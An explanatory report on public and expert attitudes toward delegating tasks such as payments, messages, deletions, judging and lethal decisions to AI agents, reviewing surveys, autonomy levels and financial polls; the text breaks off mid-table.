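# Tasks people would not delegate to AI agents: public and expert judgments, actual risk and liability law

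## What does it mean to delegate a task to a software agent?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as paying a bill, sending a message or deleting a file, to reach a goal its user has set. Delegating to an agent means giving it a task and the power to carry it out. Someone who gives an agent a card number and tells it to buy a plane ticket has delegated, while someone who asks a chatbot which flight to take is only seeking advice. Such products are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Many people use agents for some errands and refuse to use them for others. Money transfers, messages sent in one's own name and deletions are good test cases for these refusals because each takes effect outside the agent and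 can be hard to undo.

Researchers and companies have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two from leading companies. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The definition a study uses affects which products it counts. The Index included only products that could make at least three tool calls on their own (a tool call is one use of an outside function, such as a web search), change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with loosely worded instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's usage records, counts any AI system with tools that let it act. An assistant that only sends meeting reminders would be an agent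 in Anthropic's study but probably not in the Index.

Delegation is an older idea, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, carry over from human organisations to software. On their account, dividing a job into parts is not enough. Whoever delegates also transfers authority and responsibility, which raises the matter of who answers for the outcome. (Lawyers use "authority" more narrowly, for the power to bind another person.)

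### Four things a person can hand over

A traveller can delegate some or all of the work of finding, booking and paying for a flight to a software agent. If the traveller wants only advice, the agent compares fares and recommends one, and the traveller does the rest. If the traveller also delegates preparation, the agent opens the airline's website, picks the fare, enters the passenger's name and stops at the payment page. The committing step is the action that makes the result take effect outside the agent. Here it is pressing the pay button, after which money leaves the account and the airline issues a ticket. Standing authority is permission to take that step repeatedly without asking, as when the traveller tells the agent to book the cheapest flight home every second Friday for under $200. The traveller has then approved a rule and may never look at the individual bookings.

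Messages and deletions also have a preparation step and a committing step. Drafting a reply or listing files that look unnecessary is preparation, and sending the reply or deleting the files commits the action.

Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction based on reversibility, meaning how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an action's effects. They class a financial trade, an email to an outsider and the deletion of a database as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. The two distinctions often coincide, but a refundable ticket is a committed purchase that the traveller can still undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, likewise distinguishes sharply between deleting something a user can easily restore and making an irreversible system change. Some coding agents, including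 GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, also let the user either approve a single action or grant standing authority for a session or longer.

An adviser can have more power over a decision than it seems to. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that select the options a manager sees, while the manager keeps the right to approve one. Similarly, an agent that shows a traveller three of sixty fares has done most of the choosing, even though the traveller makes the final selection and pays.

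### The user's role while the agent works

An approval step is a pause in which the agent shows what it is about to do and waits for a person's consent. It is one of several ways to keep a user involved, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, puts them in order. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and they name each of five levels after the role the user plays. Their own example is a research report. Applied to the flight, the levels look like this:

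| Level | User's role | The flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveller plans and books; the agent summarises fares on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Traveller and agent share the work, and the traveller can take over any part of it. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and searches, and asks about dates and airlines; the traveller can request changes but may have no way to take over. |
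| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the flight and turns to the traveller only for a missing password or for consent to pay. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent buys the ticket; the traveller can read the log or switch the agent off. |

In this scheme, developers choose the level separately from the model's capability, so they can require even a very able model to consult the user before every action. Products at the end of 2025 differed in level. Staufer and colleagues placed ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, with user approval at sensitive points such as checkout, and Perplexity's Comet browser at levels 4 to 5, where the agent proceeds on its own once started. The level can also vary within one product. A chat window that answers a question about baggage rules at level 1 may act on websites at level 4, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate when a request will have real consequences.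 Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which participants hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

An agent can work at a high level of autonomy without the user handing over the committing step. For example, an agent that compiles a fare report every morning with nobody watching works at level 5 but buys nothing. Feng and colleagues list two open problems with approval at level 4: disengaged users may approve actions without looking, and an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need consent.

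### What "never" can mean

Someone who would "never" let an agent book a flight may mean "not yet", because present agents get dates wrong. This is a performance-based refusal, which would end if agents stopped making such mistakes. They may instead mean "never without an approval step", and would gladly let the agent search and fill the basket as long as a person presses the pay button. Or they may mean "never at all", perhaps because they enjoy planning the trip or think software should not spend a person's money. This is a principle-based refusal, which remains however well the agent performs.

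People may insist on approving an agent's actions because they doubt its accuracy or because they want to make the decision themselves. A traveller who checks the basket because agents make mistakes would stop checking after a long run of correct bookings, but one who checks because the decision to spend $600 is hers would continue however accurate the agent was.

Researchers can separate objections to current AI from objections in principle by asking people to imagine a better machine. Simon Friis and James Riley had 2,357 US adults rate occupations twice, first assuming current AI and then assuming AI that outperforms human workers at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Objections that remain in the second rating may be objections in principle. But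 the ratings cover whole occupations, so they don't measure whether a person would accept an agent that stops at the payment page. People's stated reasons also help, though they include both kinds of objection. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Yijia Shao and colleagues, reports that the main concerns among workers who resisted automation were distrust of AI's accuracy or reliability (45.0%), fear for their jobs (23.0%) and AI's lack of human qualities (16.3%). Greater accuracy would reduce the distrust but might well increase the fear for jobs.

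A single survey answer may not show which parts of a task a person would delegate, or why they would keep the rest. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it "could do this task for you completely", on a scale from "None" to "The entire amount". A traveller who would let an agent do everything except pay might answer "A lot", since searching is most of the work, or "None", if she takes the task to be the purchase itself. The question assumes that the system can do the task, so people should not answer "None" just because they think AI is not yet good enough. Yet the survey still offered people who answered "None" or "A little" the consequences of AI errors as a possible reason, along with a desire for human judgment or oversight and the personal nature of the activity.

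That list captures part of what the scale misses, but it does not show whether an approval step would satisfy the people who want oversight. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents to describe in their own words how the AI should do the task, and one wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only people who accepted some automation saw that question, so those who answered "None" could not use it to ask for an approval step.

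A survey item can be unclear even when it contains the word "never". *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measures principled opposition partly by agreement that machines should never "make decisions about life and death without human control". Read literally, this statement rules out only machines that make these decisions without human control. The other two statements used to measure opposition, which call autonomous weapons a violation of ethical norms and their use morally unacceptable, come closer to rejecting these weapons entirely.

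Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment in May 2026, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, that could distinguish between these readings. About 1,500 US adults evaluate AI in roles such as judge or weapon, under either full autonomy or human oversight, and state the smallest improvement that would win their support. If people readily name an improvement under oversight but not under full autonomy, they object to the absence of a human. If they name none in either case, they object to the use of AI.

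### The 2019 framework behind task-by-task surveys

Surveys that go through delegation one task at a time descend from Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*. The study is now history, since it came out three years before ChatGPT, but later researchers still use its framework, which explains a decision to delegate by four factors:

- motivation: whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or finds it valuable;
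- difficulty: the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes, and confidence in a human's ability to do it;
- risk: whether someone must answer for mistakes, how likely failure is and how much harm it would do;
- trust: belief in the machine's ability and in its alignment with the person's interests, and the need for explanations.

Lubars and Tan chose 100 tasks, from brushing one's teeth to deciding on airstrikes, and recruited about 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw one random task. Half imagined doing it themselves, and half imagined asking a qualified person to do it. After rating statements about the factors, they chose among full AI automation, AI in the lead with human help, a human in the lead with AI help, and no AI. When AI is in the lead, it asks for suggestions or confirmation "when appropriate", so it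 is unclear whether it would stop before the committing step.

People most often wanted a human to lead with help from AI, and none of the 100 tasks had an average preference for full automation. Trust was the factor most closely related to willingness to delegate. Belief in the machine's ability correlated with willingness at 0.52 among people who imagined the task as their own and 0.59 among those who imagined an expert doing it. Contrary to Lubars and Tan's expectation, risk and motivation showed no significant correlation after they corrected for the number of tests. Motivation still seemed to matter for some tasks. People were more willing to delegate scheduling an important business meeting than reading bedtime stories to their child, though they rated scheduling the meeting as riskier.

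The averages for single tasks are rough. At most five people judged each task in each version, so the comparison of the meeting with the bedtime story uses at most ten answers. Agreement between people was also close to chance for personal tasks (0.063 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation with trust is more reliable, but the same person gave both ratings within a few minutes, and it cannot show that trust leads to delegation. The survey also described an AI agent only vaguely, as "a computer, machine, robot, or some other form of automation".

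### What each kind of evidence can show

Opinion polls sample a cross-section of the public and can track its attitudes over the years. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That figure doesn't show whether the same people would let an agent pay for a flight.

Scenario surveys describe a concrete task and ask what the respondent would want, so they can compare many tasks under the same wording or change one feature at a time. Their weakness is that the tasks are hypothetical. Wheeler and colleagues caution that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits, and that their respondents were unusually familiar with AI.

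Laboratory studies record what people do when they have a working agent. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 participants an agent for errands such as booking flights and paying by card. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students completed 16 tasks in a web application, including creating and deleting records, and 50 of them had an AI assistant. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in use of the assistant, and the students were not significantly more reluctant to delegate deletions. But the application was built for the experiment, so deleting the wrong record had little effect on the students.

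Usage records come from people with real work at stake. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Growing trust may explain the rise, but users who disliked the agent had probably quit long before their 750th session. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, in a sample of nearly a million tool calls that Claude itself classified. That share would be small even if every task ended in an irreversible action, since booking a flight may take dozens of searches and clicks but only one payment, so it doesn't show that people keep irreversible actions for themselves. The sample covers only one company's models, almost half of it is software engineering, and it excludes people who refuse to use agents at all.

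## Which tasks do people refuse, and would better agents change their minds?

Most American AI users would hand over at least part of most everyday tasks. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 respondents how much of each of nine tasks they wanted AI to do, which gave 2,601 answers. In 16.0% of these answers people wanted AI to do none of the task, and in 15.0% they wanted it to do everything. The remaining answers were "a little" (17.7%), "a moderate amount" (25.6%) and "a lot" (25.8%).

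The tasks came from nine areas of life, one drawn at random from each. Refusals were most common for mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% of answers were "none", and least common for learning (9.7%) and travel (10.4%). Personal finance had the second-highest share of refusals (18.7%), but also the third-highest share of answers that gave the AI the entire task (17.0%), after communication (25.3%) and travel (21.1%).

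The finance tasks were mostly paperwork, such as analysing accounts, tracking a budget and managing subscriptions, and none involved sending money to anyone. Booking flights and hotels, the task closest to a purchase, counted as travel. The communication tasks included drafting emails and arranging appointments. No task involved deleting files. Wheeler and colleagues did not compare single tasks because each drew fewer than 60 answers on average. The refusals in finance may have come mainly from people asked about cancelling subscriptions, or may have been spread evenly over all five finance tasks.

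### Trust, privacy and fulfilment

Wheeler and colleagues used a regression to estimate how strongly each of several factors was associated with wanting more automation, holding the others constant. They scored the amount of automation people wanted from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.473 more points of automation. The difference between no trust and complete trust therefore corresponds to about 1.9 points, nearly half of the automation scale. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the same task (0.164 points) or expected to save money (0.074 points for each point on the scale).

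Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling had a small effect in the opposite direction. Each additional point of worry was associated with 0.077 points less automation, a difference of about 0.3 points between no worry and extreme worry. This is the only objection in the model that a more capable agent would not resolve, because it would take over even more of the activity that the person values.

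The large coefficient for trust suggests that most reluctance comes from doubts about how well agents would perform, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Respondents rated their trust in an agent "to complete this task for you" shortly after stating how much of that task they would give it. Someone who thinks software should not be involved in a person's therapy journal might well give a low answer to both questions, however competent the software is.

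Privacy concern had no independent effect (coefficient 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero), but it may still contribute to refusals. It was highest for mental health and personal finance, at 3.32 out of 5 in each, the two areas with the most refusals. People who worry about their data may trust an agent less as a result, and that effect would be counted under trust in a model that holds trust constant.

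The sample was favourable to AI. All respondents had used it, 61.9% had a positive or very positive attitude towards it, and 88.2% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, so the refusal rate among US adults in general is probably higher than 16.0%.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. The respondents' descriptions only modestly support this conclusion. In 48.0% of 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do a task, respondents asked it to carry out the task or act for them, while in 8.8% they explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a human. Some respondents may not have mentioned an approval step because they took it for granted.

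### Five qualities that predict acceptance

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered 100 uses, including many that no private person would ever delegate. The 589 US participants matched the population on sex, age and political affiliation. Each rated 12 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so about 70 people rated each use. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide on launching nuclear bombs to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant, one of 20 items about how people treat AI.

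Before rating acceptability, participants ticked which of five qualities applied to each use: it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. Eriksson and colleagues had tested twelve qualities in a pilot study with 120 people and chosen the five that best predicted acceptance. The table shows the percentage of people who ticked each quality for eight of the uses.

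| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 38% | 62% | 64% |
| Determining criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Serving as judge in small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| Making one's dating profile more attractive or successful | 3.23 | 19% | 48% | 84% | 35% | 35% |
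| Making autonomous financial decisions, including trading stocks | 4.00 | 78% | 42% | 15% | 11% | 28% |
| Managing personal finances | 4.25 | 79% | 44% | 1% | 7% | 38% |
| Replying automatically to social invitations and messages | 4.43 | 21% | 56% | 29% | 24% | 31% |
| Managing grocery needs and placing automatic orders | 5.74 | 16% | 80% | 0% | 6% | 20% |

Eriksson and colleagues then predicted each use's acceptability from these percentages. They fitted an equation to 99 of the uses, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in the uses' average ratings.

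They also fitted separate equations for personal and organisational uses. The personal one shows how the method works:

acceptability = 3.90 + 2.72 × benefit − 1.04 × risk − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

In the equation, each quality is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. For managing personal finances, 44% of people saw a benefit, which adds 1.20 points, and 79% saw a risk, which subtracts 0.82. The equation gives a rating of 4.11, close to the actual 4.25. Only 42% of people called a romantic relationship with an AI robot risky, but 97% called it unnatural, which subtracts 1.54 points. The equation gives 1.91, and the actual rating was 1.89.

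With risk and benefit as the only predictors, the share of variance explained falls from 91.4% to 69.6%, because people reject some uses they consider fairly safe. For example, few people thought it risky to have AI improve a dating profile, and almost half saw a benefit, but 84% called it dishonest and, on average, people rated it unacceptable.

The 91.4% is for ratings averaged over some 70 people. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the equation predicts how the public ranks the uses much better than it predicts what a particular person thinks. Differences between uses accounted for 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings. The same people also ticked the qualities and rated acceptability in one survey, so someone who dislikes AI judges may tick "risky" and "dishonest" to express that dislike. In that case, the qualities don't explain the rating.

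Eriksson and colleagues addressed this with a stricter test. For each use, they calculated percentages separately for the people who found it acceptable and those who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two groups. This kept an unpopular use from appearing riskier just because more of its raters disliked it. The five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variance. That figure is probably too low, because the test also removes real differences. A use may be unpopular because many people have noticed that it is risky. And where almost everyone rejects a use, the accepting group may contain only a handful of people, which makes its percentages unreliable. The true explanatory power of the five qualities probably lies between the two figures.

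Supporters and opponents largely agreed on which uses were riskier than others (a correlation of 0.69), but hardly agreed on which were more beneficial (0.20).

The study has since appeared in a journal as *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (2026), with the same sample size and 91.4% figure.

### Why money tasks are different

More people called it risky to let AI manage personal finances (79%) than to let it judge small claims (68%), yet respondents rated managing finances 1.6 points more acceptable. Almost nobody found it dishonest or unnatural to let AI manage one's money. Autonomous financial decisions drew similar but slightly less favourable responses, and their average rating was exactly neutral. People mainly fear that the agent will lose their money, and a sufficiently reliable agent could overcome that objection.

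The high rating for automatic grocery orders supports this reading. An agent that restocks the kitchen spends its user's money under standing authority, without asking about each order, and people rated this among the most acceptable of the 100 uses. If they objected in principle to software that spends money, they should have objected to groceries too. A wrong delivery of milk is a small loss, however, and only 16% called the arrangement risky. (Groceries also differ from stocks in other ways, such as how often people buy them and how well an agent can learn their habits.)

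By contrast, only 21% of people considered automatic replies to friends risky, but 29% considered them dishonest and 24% unnatural. Better writing would do little to satisfy these people, because they object to a machine writing the reply instead of the friend. They are a minority, and the average rating for automatic replies, 4.43, is slightly higher than for managing finances.

Participants rated whole arrangements, not individual steps. Someone who accepted AI that manages personal finances may have imagined a budgeting tool or an agent that pays bills without being asked. The item about trading stocks is clearer because it describes the decisions as autonomous, and participants rated it lower.

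### Ratings of a better and cheaper machine

In their October 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley asked people to imagine that AI had improved, which Eriksson and colleagues did not do. Each participant read the official titles and descriptions of ten occupations, drawn from a set of 940, and judged whether AI should assist the workers or fully automate their core tasks. They answered first for today's AI and then for a better and cheaper AI.

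In *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar presentation on the paper, Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) report that the share of occupations in which a majority supported automation rose from 30% to 58%. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes resistance in some occupations, including clerks, transportation planners and data entry keyers, as based on performance, meaning that people objected to the quality of today's machines.

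To identify objections of principle, Friis and Riley measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. Participants rated seven statements from 1 to 7, including that machines should stay out of the job however far AI advances and that they would feel betrayed to learn someone had used AI in it. The researchers averaged each person's seven ratings, then averaged those scores across everyone who had rated the occupation. They classed an occupation as repugnant only if the 95% confidence interval of its average, a range that allows for chance variation in who answered, lay entirely above the neutral point of 4. They called the use of AI permissible if the interval lay entirely below 4, and the public ambivalent if it included 4.

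About 12% of occupations remained off limits, according to page 9 of the paper, which Downes and colleagues cite. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists clergy, childcare workers and therapists among them, and *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article about the study, adds funeral directors, athletes and artists. The 12% figure depends partly on the sample size. Only about 25 people rated each occupation, so the confidence intervals were wide, and many occupations may have been classed as ambivalent because too few people rated them. A larger survey would probably reclassify some of these as repugnant and others as permissible.

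The off-limits group is much smaller than the group of occupations that people were unwilling to automate. Nearly 42% of occupations, including nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers, lacked majority support for automation even if a machine were better and cheaper than a human. Around three in ten occupations therefore lacked majority support without clearly provoking repugnance. Performance can't be the whole reason, because participants had just assumed that the machine would perform excellently, though perhaps they didn't believe this about a nuclear reactor. They may also have worried about bakers' jobs, or simply liked having a human baker. People can keep such preferences for a long time without thinking it wrong to use AI.

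The shift from 30% to 58% has limits too. It counts only occupations where support crossed 50%, so a rise from 49% to 51% counts but one from 10% to 45% does not. Participants also rated the two scenarios in succession, and some may have raised their second rating because they thought a higher one was expected. They were not rating their own jobs, either. Riley warns in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* that such answers are easy to give hypothetically and that people may be less comfortable once automation starts.

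It is also hard to infer what people think of a single action from their views on automating a whole occupation. Childcare workers comfort children, but they also order supplies and write to parents. A father who would never leave his daughter with a machine might let an agent reorder nappies. Someone else may support automating bookkeepers' work but still insist on approving every payment from her own account, because that money is hers.

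Academics and communications professionals interviewed by Downes and colleagues made fine distinctions between the tasks they would and would not use AI for. One academic would use generative AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, since "that wouldn't be my contribution". Another used it to learn software but not for writing, because the result would not feel honest. A survey question about whether AI should automate lecturers would miss both distinctions.

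Friis and Riley's participants made a similar distinction between assistance and replacement. Support for using AI to assist workers was 94% with current technology and nearly 96% with the imagined version. So for most occupations, people who oppose automation want a human to remain in the job but don't object to AI being involved. An agent that prepares work for a person to approve might satisfy many of them.

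### Lethal and judicial decisions

People come closest to refusing outright when a machine would decide whether to kill. On a seven-point scale, participants in Eriksson and colleagues' study rated decisions about launching conventional bombs or missiles at 1.34, barely above nuclear bombs. But answers depend on how the question describes the weapon. *Beyond Killer Robots* reports how 9,000 people in nine countries rated six military uses of AI in January 2026, using the same kind of scale. A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention had the lowest average rating of the six in every country, but only in the United Kingdom was that average below the midpoint of 4, at 3.89. American respondents were thus, on average, at least neutral towards an autonomous weapon that defends against an enemy, while Eriksson and colleagues' American participants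 overwhelmingly rejected AI that decides on bombs with no stated target.

The military study also measured principled opposition, with statements such as the one about life-and-death decisions without human control. Principled opposition had practically no association with support for the six uses taken together (−0.02 on a standardised scale, where 0 means no association), which suggests that the measure did not capture a broad moral objection to military AI. For the autonomous weapon alone, the association was clearly negative (−0.17). These answers are consistent, since a person can reject machines that kill on their own and accept AI that analyses satellite images.

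Even for the autonomous weapon, however, a general belief that AI benefits society predicted people's ratings about four times as strongly (0.74) as principled opposition did. Many people seem to judge the weapon partly by what they expect AI to achieve, and might change their minds. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, though. People who saw more risk in AI also supported the weapon more, which the study attributes to a fear of falling behind rival states. The same pattern would appear if some people tended to give high ratings to every question, and that tendency would also hide some of the effect of principled opposition.

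People object to AI making judicial decisions almost as much as lethal ones. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, acceptability ratings rose as the stakes fell, from 1.85 for criminal sentences to 2.42 for asylum and immigration cases, 2.64 for small claims and 3.70 for traffic tickets and other minor penalties, but all four were on the unacceptable side of the scale. Half of the participants called an AI judge in small claims unnatural, and two thirds thought it reduced accountability. For AI managing personal finances, the shares were 7% and 38%.

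Eriksson and colleagues' equation for organisational uses can be used to estimate roughly how ratings might change if agents performed better. It predicts a rating of 1.83 for criminal sentencing. If nobody saw any risk and the other four percentages stayed the same, the predicted rating would rise to 3.32, still below the neutral point of 4. To reach 4, about 85% of people would also have to see a benefit, compared with 20% now. The predicted rating for managing personal finances would rise from 4.11 to 4.93 if nobody saw any risk. These calculations may not show how opinions would actually change, because the equation describes how uses differ from one another at one time, and people who came to regard an AI judge as safe might also stop finding it unnatural. The sentencing item also specified that no human would review the result, so its low rating does not show that people reject AI that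 proposes a sentence to a judge.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint on why people oppose four applications of AI, provides more direct evidence on legal AI. For AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI, most opponents disregarded the potential risks and benefits. This need not conflict with Friis and Riley's finding that most resistance fades when AI improves. They counted occupations by what the majority wanted, whereas the preprint looked only at people who already opposed an application. A majority may come to accept AI in a profession while the firmest opponents still reject it.

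*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* also reports that a single attitude best explains people's views of different AI applications, so someone who opposes AI art on moral grounds is likely to oppose legal AI as well. People may therefore refuse a particular task partly because they reject AI in general. But this general attitude can't explain why the same population rates grocery orders at 5.74 and sentencing at 1.85.

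### Experience and acceptance

People who have used AI more tend to accept more uses of it. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, the correlation between overall experience with AI and acceptance was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in acceptance between people. Experience with a particular use was more strongly correlated with acceptance of that use, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses. People with experience of a use also saw more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness. These perceptions accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance.

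In the journal version, Eriksson and colleagues call this "a key psychological mechanism for attitude change". But they questioned each person only once, so they could not observe attitudes change. People who approve of a use are more likely to try it, which alone would produce a correlation. The same problem affects Wheeler and colleagues' finding that people who had used AI for a task wanted more of it automated.

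Uses that an organisation imposes offer a better test, because people encounter them whether or not they approve. Callers to a customer service line, for example, may get an AI system without choosing one. The typical correlation between experience and acceptance was 0.21 for organisational uses, lower than for personal uses but still positive. This suggests that self-selection explains some of the link and that familiarity may explain some of the rest.

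People have very little experience with AI making the decisions they most reject delegating. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average experience was 1.27 for AI sentencing and 1.65 for AI that manages personal finances. Wider use of AI also does not guarantee wider acceptance. *AI: the growing UK pushback*, from King's College London's Digital Future Institute and the responsible AI research programme RAi UK, describes a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults. The survey found that people were becoming more cautious about AI even as they acknowledged its uses and benefits.

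### Refusals that would outlast a better agent

The clearest refusals on principle concern care, counselling and religious life. Friis and Riley found that people still objected to AI therapists, childcare workers and clergy when they assumed the machine was superior. Wheeler and colleagues used a different method, asking about an AI that could do the whole task, and found much the same, with by far the most refusals in mental health and emotional support. But people mainly object to AI replacing humans. In about two thirds of the answers on mental health, they accepted at least a little AI involvement, and when they described what they wanted for emotional distress, they asked for help or collaboration in 91.9% of the answers.

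Decisions to kill or punish probably belong in the same category, at least when no human reviews them. The evidence is less direct, because Eriksson and colleagues did not ask about a better machine and answers in the military study depended heavily on wording.

Most people who refuse to let an agent handle money seem to do so because they doubt it would do the job well. They see a large risk but almost nothing morally wrong, and they readily accept automatic spending when little can be lost. Messages are less clear-cut, since a minority considers an automatic reply dishonest however well the agent writes it. Neither Wheeler and colleagues nor Eriksson and colleagues included an agent that deletes its user's files. People may fear losing something they need, or they may want to decide for themselves what to throw away, and a more accurate agent would remove only the fear.

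## Will people let an agent move their money?

In most polls, a minority of people, from under 10% to almost 40%, would let an agent pay or move money without asking them first. When one company asked about payments of up to £100, a majority would allow it. Much of the variation comes from the questions, which differ in what the agent would do, whether it would stop for approval, how much it could spend and which company would back it.

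Most of the polls' sponsors sell payment, identity or fraud-detection services. Fraud-detection companies benefit if consumers are afraid, and payment companies benefit if consumers seem ready to buy. A consumer organisation and a financial regulator have less to gain from either answer, so their polls deserve the most weight.

### The consumer and regulator polls

Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) has the best sample. NORC at the University of Chicago questioned 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025, using a panel that it recruits by random sampling of households. It asked how comfortable they would be with an agent taking five actions "on your behalf, without needing your approval each time".

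| Action | At least somewhat uncomfortable | Very uncomfortable | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to cheaper insurance or credit | 56% | 32% | 13% |
| Moving money between one's own accounts to avoid fees | 57% | 34% | 11% |
| Buying and selling investments | 62% | 37% | 14% |
| Buying routine products or services | 64% | 39% | 12% |
| Applying for a loan or credit card | 74% | 54% | 11% |

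In all five cases the agent decides when to act. For example, it buys routine products "when it notices I'm running low". Some people who dislike that might accept an agent that buys coffee when told to. The result for routine purchases also seems to conflict with the high rating Eriksson and colleagues' participants gave automatic grocery orders. But those participants were judging whether this use of AI is acceptable, and people can find something acceptable without wanting it for themselves.

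*AI Consumer Research*, a poll for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), shows how much difference an approval step makes. In April 2026 the research company Yonder described one of five financial services to each of 5,026 people with a bank account. Each person saw three increasingly autonomous versions of the service and said how likely they would be to use each if it were available now. The table shows the percentage who said they would definitely or probably use each version.

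| Service | Advice only | Acts with approval each time | Acts alone within preset rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between one's own accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| All five | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Removing the approval step reduced the share of people willing to use the agent from 30% to 20%. But 52% would not use even the version that only gives advice, so most of the 68% who rejected the autonomous version probably object to more than its autonomy. The order of the questions may also have exaggerated the decline, since people who see an agent gain power at each step may feel they should be more cautious.

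Moving money between one's own accounts was among the most acceptable actions in the American poll but the least popular service in the British one. The British result probably reflects low demand. Only 24% wanted the advice-only version, which warns of problems such as a bill the account can't cover, and willingness fell by 8 points when the AI could move the money by itself, compared with 22 points for insurance.

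### Buying with and without approval

The commercial polls deal mostly with shopping. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on one by SEON, a fraud-prevention company. The card network Visa has sponsored several. *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026) presents one by the Harris Poll. *Visa research maps consumer and business readiness for agentic commerce* (The Paypers) covers another, for which Visa and Morning Consult questioned 2,000 US adults, according to Chain Store Age. A Visa subsidiary also commissioned the *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026). *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Accenture. The European study of November 2026 comes from the Norwegian digital identity company Signicat. *Consumers not ready for AI to make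 purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) and the Taiwanese news site yam News report its results.

| Sponsor | Source | Respondents | What the AI would do | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEON | Bacudo | 2,026 US adults | Use their card details for a purchase they had requested | 50% uncomfortable |
| Visa | Forestell | 2,065 US consumers | Handle payment transactions on their behalf | 23% trust generative AI to do this |
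| Visa | The Paypers | 2,000 US adults | Complete a purchase autonomously | 38% comfortable |
| Visa Acceptance Solutions | PYMNTS Intelligence | 5,241 consumers in the US, Brazil and the UAE | Start a purchase that they approve | 44% would allow it |
| Accenture | Wright and colleagues | 25,590 consumers in 16 countries | Choose a product within set limits, with approval before payment | 32% would allow it |
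| Accenture | Wright and colleagues | The same | Choose and pay within set limits, without approval | 9% would allow it |
| Signicat | yam News | 4,050 adults in nine European countries who had applied for a financial product in the past year | Make purchases on their behalf | 69% uncomfortable |

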